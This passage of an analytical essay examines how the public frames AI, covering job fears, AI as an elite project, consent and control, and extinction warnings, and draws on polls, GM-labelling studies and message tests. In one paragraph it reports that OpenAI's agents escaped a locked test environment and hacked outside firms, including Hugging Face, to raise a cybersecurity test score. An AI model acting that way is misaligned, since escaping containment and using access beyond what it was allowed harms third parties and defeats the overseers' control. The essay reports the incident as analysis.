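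Ford expects the gap to close as more people use AI. Quinnipiac's polls offer a rough check. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting job losses and the share of workers worried about their own jobs both rose. The second share grew from 38% to 43% of the first, which is the direction he predicts, but the gap between them widened from 35 to 40 percentage points.

### Layoffs and hiring in late 2026

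Companies have so far blamed AI for only a small share of American layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Unemployment was 4% in November, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000.

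The count of layoffs attributed to AI can be too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, or too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, attributed 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May and 1,265 in October. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives a figure of 20,992 for November and 142,393 for the first 11 months of the year. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts over those months at 692,510, so employers blamed AI for about a fifth of them. That total was 41% lower than a year earlier.

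Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting this figure from the job losses would be a mistake, since it is an estimate and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The new jobs also go to different people. An electrician in Louisiana may be doing very well out of AI while a call-centre worker in Ohio is not. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) cites a Goldman analysis that puts American call-centre employment 39% below its trend.

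Company surveys point to small effects on employment overall. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 2026. Infobae reports that 11% of firms that used AI had cut staff in the past year, against 12% of those that didn't, and that 39% of the firms using AI had grown. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%. This is another sign that people who fear for jobs in general worry less about the jobs around them.

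Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) found no widespread job losses in the payroll records of millions of Americans up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which accounting for remote work considerably shrinks the apparent effect, and other studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring. Another objection is in the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). An OECD survey of employers gives some support to the Stanford finding. Among employers who said AI had played a part in staff cuts, 47% thought inexperienced employees had suffered more and 9% thought the opposite,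 but this group made up only 1.7% of firms that use AI.

This suggests that the under-30s, whose fears have risen fastest recently, are worried about the right group. It doesn't refute the view of the 71%, who were asked about the next 20 years.

### An elite project

The journalist Jasmine Sun gave the class frame for AI its best-known formulation in April 2026. Her *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In Sun's account, AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires make the technology and push it onto an unwilling public to lay people off and surveil them. They care little, she writes, whether ChatGPT is useful. The definition also includes part of the control frame, because the public never agreed to the project.

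Sun wrote just after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone else fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Nobody was hurt. A note left at the councillor's door read "NO DATA CENTERS". The suspect in the attack on Altman had written about human extinction, but also that AI executives were gambling with the lives of people they were nothing like, so he evidently both feared extinction and resented the rich.

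AI executives have supplied much of the material for the class frame. Sun notes that a popular video by Senator Bernie Sanders consists largely of clips of them predicting mass job losses. In an interview with Sun, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, brought up talk in AI circles of a "permanent underclass" of people whom AI leaves with nothing to sell. OpenAI, one of the companies accused, has since proposed a public wealth fund to share the gains. The New Republic discusses this proposal alongside the millions of dollars that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given to a group that fights state AI laws.

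Sun describes a worldview but doesn't measure how many people hold it. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* questions whether most people are forming a new worldview about AI, and interprets the anger as existing resentment of elites, now directed at AI. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who similarly says that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of how the last 20 years of technology went.

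### Grievance

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case that AI has become part of an older sense of grievance. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI, while men and better-off people were more optimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with a separate survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which wealthier people trusted institutions more and poorer people were more likely to feel wronged. They conclude that people see AI as part of a system that either works for them or doesn't. In the Seismic survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

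The link between the two surveys is an inference. Richer people may like AI simply because they own shares or do work it helps with. Asking the same people about their income, grievances and views of AI would help to separate these explanations.

Seismic's own message test is evidence against the thesis that resentment of the powerful drives most of the worry. In October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, and those about inequality were among the weakest, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more than to anything else. If resentment mattered that much, messages accusing the powerful should have done better. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so they were worried without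 seeing the problem as one of class. Opinion may have shifted since, as the test took place six months before Sun wrote.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and they note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than Americans. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports a European Central Bank survey from June in which 56% of workers who used AI said they got more done. Respondents were still more likely to expect AI to endanger their job over the coming year than to raise their household's income. Workers who get more done but don't expect to earn more already hold a view close to the class frame.

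### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of political groups funded largely by AI investors and executives spent about $117 million on the American elections of November 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Leading the Future began in August 2025 and Public First followed months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results.

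| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
| Donors include | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Total spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Race of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against | $15 million in favour |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |

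Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June although his side spent nearly twice as much as the other side. Leading the Future's high success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the donors had realised how unpopular AI was. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested about the Bores race.

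Voters who saw AI as an elite project could easily explain all this. The two networks disagreed about regulation, but AI money funded both, so a voter who distrusted the industry could reasonably distrust even the side that wanted rules. The spending doesn't seem to have won much goodwill. In an exit poll for NBC, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### Cheap AI for people with little money

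Defenders of AI reply that poorer people stand to gain more from it than the rich. Rich people have always been able to pay for lawyers, tutors and doctors, and a chatbot offers everyone else some of that help for little or nothing, whereas GM soya offered consumers no comparable benefit.

The best evidence comes from workplaces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With it, agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about 30%, while the most skilled hardly improved. This is compatible with the gap in young people's employment, which Brynjolfsson also helped find, because an employer whose beginners reach expert standard within weeks may need fewer beginners, or may pay its experts less.

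Results outside the workplace are more mixed. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who spent six weeks in after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher did clearly better in tests than pupils who got no extra lessons, though some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching. In Kenya, researchers gave hundreds of small-business owners an AI adviser on their phones. It made no detectable difference on average, but owners who had been doing well did at least 15% better and those who had been struggling did about 10% worse, apparently because the two groups asked for help with different problems.

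AI has reached poorer countries quickly. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) cites World Bank figures in which the share of formal Nigerian businesses using AI rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, the same as in the United States. These figures measure how many firms use AI at all, not how much they gain from it. The same article reports an OECD finding that the gap in AI use between large and small companies grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. A firm with 30 employees can buy the same chatbot as its biggest rival, but it probably can't afford the engineers to build it into the business.

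## Control: who decides, and whether AI can be stopped

A worker could get a fair share of what AI earns a company and still object that nobody asked whether they wanted to work with it. The control frame includes such complaints about consent as well as the fear of runaway AI, meaning advanced systems that nobody can steer, correct or switch off.

### Two meanings of "human control"

In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, a group of Amazon employees made the complaint about consent, writing that "Amazon is forcing us to use AI" while it invests in a future where it can discard them more easily. Their complaint would be just as strong if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly.

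Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, is in nearly the opposite position. He works on AI by choice, and according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, he puts the chance that it will kill all humans within a decade above 10%.

The phrase "human control" covers both who decides and whether AI can be stopped. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in September 2026 that AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays "under human control". The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that he also warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, a concern about who decides. A surveillance system that obeys the police perfectly is under human control, but the people it watches may never have agreed to it.

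The remedies differ too. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. A working switch would reassure someone who fears runaway AI, but it would not help an Amazon employee who wants to be able to say no.

### What labels gave shoppers

The usual answer to the complaint about consent to GM food was a label. A label lets shoppers refuse the food without persuading anyone that it is dangerous, and shoppers who don't mind can ignore the label. Many scientific organisations opposed compulsory labels because they feared people would read them as warnings.

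Americans have consistently told pollsters that they want labels, but have been less willing to vote for them. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected compulsory labelling after food and seed companies spent over $40 million campaigning against it.

A label is useful only if the shop also sells an alternative. The EU requires labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient, but shoppers there rarely see one because supermarkets dropped the products. The rule also doesn't cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so a European who avoids every labelled product probably still eats food that depends on GM soya.

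### Vermont's labels

Vermont is the only American state to have put its own law on labelling genetically engineered food into effect. From 1 July 2016, packages of this food sold there had to carry a statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". Congress overrode the law within weeks, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compares opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the United States before and after the labels appeared, using answers from 7,871 people, about a third of them in Vermont. In the table, answers run from 1 to 5, and higher numbers mean more opposition or concern.

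| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont, so that anything affecting the whole country cancels out:

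effect of labels = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

With the averages for each period, this is (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229), or about −0.28 points. Opposition fell in Vermont and rose very slightly elsewhere.

The study is best known for its claim that labels reduced opposition by 19%. That figure comes from a more elaborate model that gives Vermont its own trend over time. Opposition there was rising before the labels, so the model assumes it would have kept rising, which enlarges the estimated effect to −0.594. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by 3.077, the predicted level of opposition in Vermont after labelling. The percentage means little because it depends on how the scale is numbered. If the answers had run from 0 to 4, the same change would have been a 29% fall. The simpler estimate of 0.28 is about 7% of Vermont's earlier average.

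The timing also weakens the result. By March 2017 the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was about the same as in March 2014, and wider than in March 2015. Much of the measured fall therefore comes from an unusually high figure in March 2016, when Congress was debating whether to override the law, and an unusually low one that November. The effect may have faded as the labels disappeared from the shelves, or opposition may have returned to normal after a heated year.

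The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers asked people in Vermont by phone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere answered an online question about whether GM food was a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that this difference cancels out because neither question changed. That is true only if other events in 2016 affected answers to both questions in the same way.

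The study still gives no sign that the labels alarmed people, though many scientists had feared they would. It is less certain that the labels reassured anyone. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but they didn't test this. Lusk's other explanation, given in a Purdue University news release by Wallheimer, is that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be acceptable.

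### AI at work, in school and in public services

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an opt-in survey of 5,154 American adults from July 2026. About three-quarters said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers, companies when it makes decisions about customers, and schools when it assesses students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these.

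Disclosure would help them less than it helped shoppers in Vermont. A shopper who dislikes a label can buy a different product, but a job applicant who learns that software will rank their application can only accept this or give up on the job, and someone on parole has even less choice. In the same survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

An AI equivalent of the GM label would therefore need to include a way to refuse. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants when software plays a large part in screening them and how to request a different procedure, but employers can turn the request down. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for these notices and found 13. European data protection law goes further and gives people a right, with some exceptions, to refuse decisions that software alone makes about them when the effects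 are serious.

Refusing AI is harder when people share a service. A pupil whose parents object to AI tutoring needs a teacher to prepare something else, and a patient who wants no AI involved in a diagnosis may wait longer for a scan result. If the alternative is slow or poor, people have little real choice, even if they are formally allowed to refuse.

People may also want a human to make the decision, whether or not they can refuse. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, 45% to 54% didn't want AI involved at all. Many of the rest accepted AI as an assistant. For example, 34% would let it assist with hiring. An employer could satisfy some of these people by leaving the final decision to a manager, though a manager who always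 approves the software's ranking would be in control only in name.

Labels on AI products might also put people off. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers in the United States and Britain rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or written by people. But this experiment measured trust in the labelled headline, whereas the Vermont surveys measured opposition to a whole technology. Readers could trust a labelled headline less and still feel better about AI because companies had stopped hiding their use of it.

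### Stories about runaway machines

People feared losing control of their creations long before AI existed. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a living creature in secret and abandons it, and it kills people he loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone. The computing pioneer Alan Turing drew on this tradition in a 1951 lecture, when he said that machines could be expected to take control at some stage and cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who destroy their machines.

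*The Terminator* (1984) gave the idea of runaway AI its best-known modern form. A military computer network called Skynet decides to exterminate humanity, and in the 1991 sequel it starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expressed both this fear and a feeling of having no say when he spoke to an Associated Press reporter in October 2026, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. He mentioned the film, said that people relate to it, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

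AI researchers usually worry about a system that pursues a goal by means nobody intended. Unlike Skynet, such a system need not hate humans. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

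Famous stories can help either side of an argument. They give people a ready-made picture of a machine out of control, but they also make the danger easy to dismiss as science fiction. Vice President JD Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," to argue that AI companies can already prevent disaster and so don't need the government to slow them down.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

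In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, a reporter who attended the first international AI safety summit that November recalls that many people then thought such threats were science fiction.

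The public may have taken the idea more seriously than many experts did. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters in which about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. A think tank that favours caution about AI commissioned the survey, and the question covered only what could eventually happen. Even so, the belief was evidently common three years before the first hacks by AI agents.

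Employees of AI companies became much more outspoken in 2026. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it too. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) points out that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

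In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the two leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had more than 172 million views. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated a 70% risk that AI will kill everyone if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive soon called for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and added that progress would still seem fast. He proposed that outside evaluators get much the same access to AI companies as employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that those countries' governments seek agreements with China and other autocracies. He followed in November with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace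 the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

*AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, all agreed within days. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not agree. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and said that Meta had delayed its AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

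"Nobody can stop AI" can mean that a machine would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, as Skynet did. It can also mean that no company or country will stop developing AI first, because each expects its rivals to carry on. This could happen even if the machine were perfectly obedient. The MyJoyOnline reporter compares the second problem with nuclear disarmament, in which nobody wanted to go first.

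Some people also think AI can't be stopped but aren't alarmed by this. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that progress speeds up by itself "once you get that ball rolling", and that the speed doesn't bother her.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people think that AI companies exaggerate the dangers for their own benefit. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes several versions of this suspicion. One is that warnings are good advertising, since a product powerful enough to kill everyone must be good enough for office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture, the idea that strict rules would leave the market to a few large companies.

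The investor Michael Burry makes the first and last of these arguments in VICE's *Why One of AI’s Biggest CEOs Is Suddenly Asking the Industry*. The conservative magazine *National Review* said it was suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation". Vance saw something of a "Trojan horse" in companies begging the government to regulate them.

Alexander's best reply is that Amodei can't have invented the worry to sell a product. Amodei was already debating how to prevent AI from destroying humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry.

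People who don't sell AI have given similar warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Researchers who worry about this may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Others have risked their own money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

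These facts make advertising a very weak explanation for why AI leaders say they are afraid. Alexander calls all the theories "clearly false", but that is too strong for the regulatory capture theory. A chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer safety rules that suit his own company. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic, but a company with billions in revenue can accommodate a team of resident evaluators far more easily than a start-up can.

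The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of whether they will slow down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that no company backing a slowdown had named a model it would delay, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. According to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026), OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and postponed its stock market listing. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, and Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

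Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay. It is still not very strong, because OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The postponed listing is harder to interpret, since a company might also delay a listing if it expects a low price.

Critics also ask why the companies don't stop if they are so afraid. But a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, so it could be afraid and still carry on. The journalist Shakeel Hashim compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down, but each has a reason not to. This defence is reasonable, though a company that didn't want to slow down could use it too.

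Americans seem to attribute mixed motives to the industry. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% said that AI companies encourage AI use to give themselves more power, and 71% said they do so to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have said both.

Sincere warnings don't make the companies popular. If Amodei is right about the danger, people can reasonably ask who gave him permission to take the risk. Coxon's accusation that the companies are gambling is about consent as well as danger, because they are staking other people's lives.

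### What Americans mean when they say yes

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. Agreement was this broad partly because the question involved no trade-off and did not define "human control", so Theusch, the Amazon employees and Nadella could all say yes.

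In the Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Fear of runaway AI is therefore widespread, but it isn't most people's main fear. Misuse would remain a danger even if every system obeyed its user, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

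Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This is better evidence that people would accept limits on AI than the AP-NORC figure is, because Quinnipiac's question mentioned a downside.

Support for a complete stop depends heavily on the other answers available.

| Poll | Support for stopping or pausing | Other answers |
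|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | just under two-thirds, until AI is proved safe | not comparable |
| Politico, September 2026 | 48% | 31% for continuing |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30%, until safety can be evaluated | 47% for slowing down |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the Politico figures. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, and more people chose it than chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

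Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies developing AI when asked who should decide. The order was much the same whether the AI matched human experts or surpassed them. Most respondents expected companies to build superhuman AI, but nearly three-quarters wanted its development to be slow and heavily regulated.

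People can believe in the danger without giving it much priority. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Ranking other issues higher doesn't mean that these voters "don't care", the phrase used in the poll's headline. Some of them may feel, as Theusch does, that they can do nothing about the danger.

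## Which frames are likely to dominate for advanced AI

A frame can dominate in three senses. It can be the most widely believed description of AI. It can be the most salient, coming to mind first and ranking high among people's concerns. Or it can be the most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition, refusing a product or changing their vote.

The frame that dominates news coverage can differ from the one that dominates public concern, as it did with GM food. In February 1999 British newspapers were full of a health story about rats and potatoes, but most of the questions in the PABE focus groups were about consent and accountability. The supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients only needed to know that some customers might shop elsewhere, not which story those customers believed.

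A similar gap already exists for AI in the United States, where Jain found that far more voters think extinction is likely than put AI among their top two issues. American officials have acted mostly on concerns about health and nature. Local governments have paused data centres, two large school districts have restricted pupils' use of AI, and nine states have sued OpenAI, largely over harm to children. Congress has passed no law limiting how capable a model may become.

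### The argument against talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, because warnings of extinction don't engage people. They say this is because people avoid the subject of death, misjudge exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare the danger to.

The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject whatever reminded them. If the theory is right, the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, will catch people's attention and then make them less receptive to the book's argument.

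The theory is a shaky basis for advice about AI. Many Labs 4, a 21-laboratory project, failed to reproduce one of its classic results. The AI stories that have drawn the most attention are also about death, specifically the suicides of teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. They explain this exception by saying that people in 1983 remembered bombed cities, so they could relate nuclear war to their own experience. That may be right, but it implies that people will face the prospect of mass death if they can picture it.

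People usually underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles repeatedly. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours caution about AI, reports in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, a system that can do a one-hour task today would be able to do a 32-hour task after five doublings, or 35 months. Someone who saw only the first doubling and expected one more hour every seven months would predict six hours.

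People who misjudge growth will find forecasts of sudden upheaval implausible, but they may still dislike AI's current speed. In a March survey of 6,594 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast and 2% said too slowly. Misjudging growth could therefore explain why people don't feel that extinction is urgent, but it wouldn't explain indifference to AI in general.

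The lack of a personal reference point seems the strongest of the three reasons. Films depict runaway AI, but audiences can dismiss them as science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates for AI.

### The message test

Their October 2025 message test checked the argument's conclusion but not its premises. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 Americans surveyed answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random and asked which would be most likely, and which least likely, to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

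Researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Each message in this test came up about 3,500 times. If respondents had picked one as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would have scored (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message because it makes them choose, while many respondents rate everything highly.

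Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children ranked second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality, mental health and extinction did poorly, with extinction last. The messages about children performed most consistently, so their exact wording seems to have mattered least.

One of the three mental health messages did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. That message was written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, it is hard to tell whether people disliked a theme or just the wording of its messages, and this applies to extinction too.

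The scores are also relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores must average about zero whatever people think of the messages. The table could look the same whether the public would sign a petition on all six themes or on none. The test therefore can't show whether a message about extinction would move anyone, only that most respondents thought the others would move them more. It also recorded what people expected to do without checking whether they did it.

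An average can also hide a committed minority. Suppose one message strongly motivates 5% of people and has no effect on the rest, while another mildly appeals to everybody. The second will have the higher average score, but the first may recruit more activists. People who object to AI on moral grounds are a minority of this kind, and their objections predicted their AI use well over a year later.

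The Seismic Foundation's own survey is another reason to look beyond the average. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted its respondents from five countries into 20 groups and picked out two as especially easy to mobilise. One group, the "World Guardians", is made up of older, fairly affluent people who vote and sign petitions. They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, but they don't feel that their own jobs are especially at risk. So some of the people most likely to act are worried on behalf of others, which doesn't fit very well with the claim that a danger has to be personal.

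According to the abstract, extinction was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age group most open to the message.

The authors also have a stake in the answer. Besides the two from Seismic, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last, but the test supported a strategy they already favoured. They hope anger about jobs and children will lead to general rules, such as testing before release and independent audits, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that campaigns could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. The states' suits against OpenAI, which combine child protection with demands about self-improving models, are an early sign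 that their hope is plausible.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the extinction warnings fear that dramatic stories about the future will make people forget the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this "distraction argument" in steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns public discussion, and then legislators' attention, towards the future. These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms.

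Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, think the causal links are unproven. ChatGPT, for example, could have caused the surges in both investment and alarm. Even if the warnings attracted money, some of it might fund work on present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on ordinary readers in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 in Britain. They read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

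Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on people's judgments of present harms were inconsistent.

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
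| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran, and it points away from distraction. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42 fall in perceived impact, which was narrowly non-significant after the same correction and was not reproduced in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter.

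This is good evidence about readers, but it has little bearing on the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, which concerns investors, executives and legislators. A senator with limited time may drop a bill on biased hiring software to work on extinction risk, even if voters still care about both.

In every group of the third experiment, people rated AI as both less capable of causing extinction and less likely to cause it than present harms. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, quotes Gilardi as saying that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The data support this, since warnings about extinction seem to add worry about extinction without removing worry about present harms.

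### What one article or talk can change

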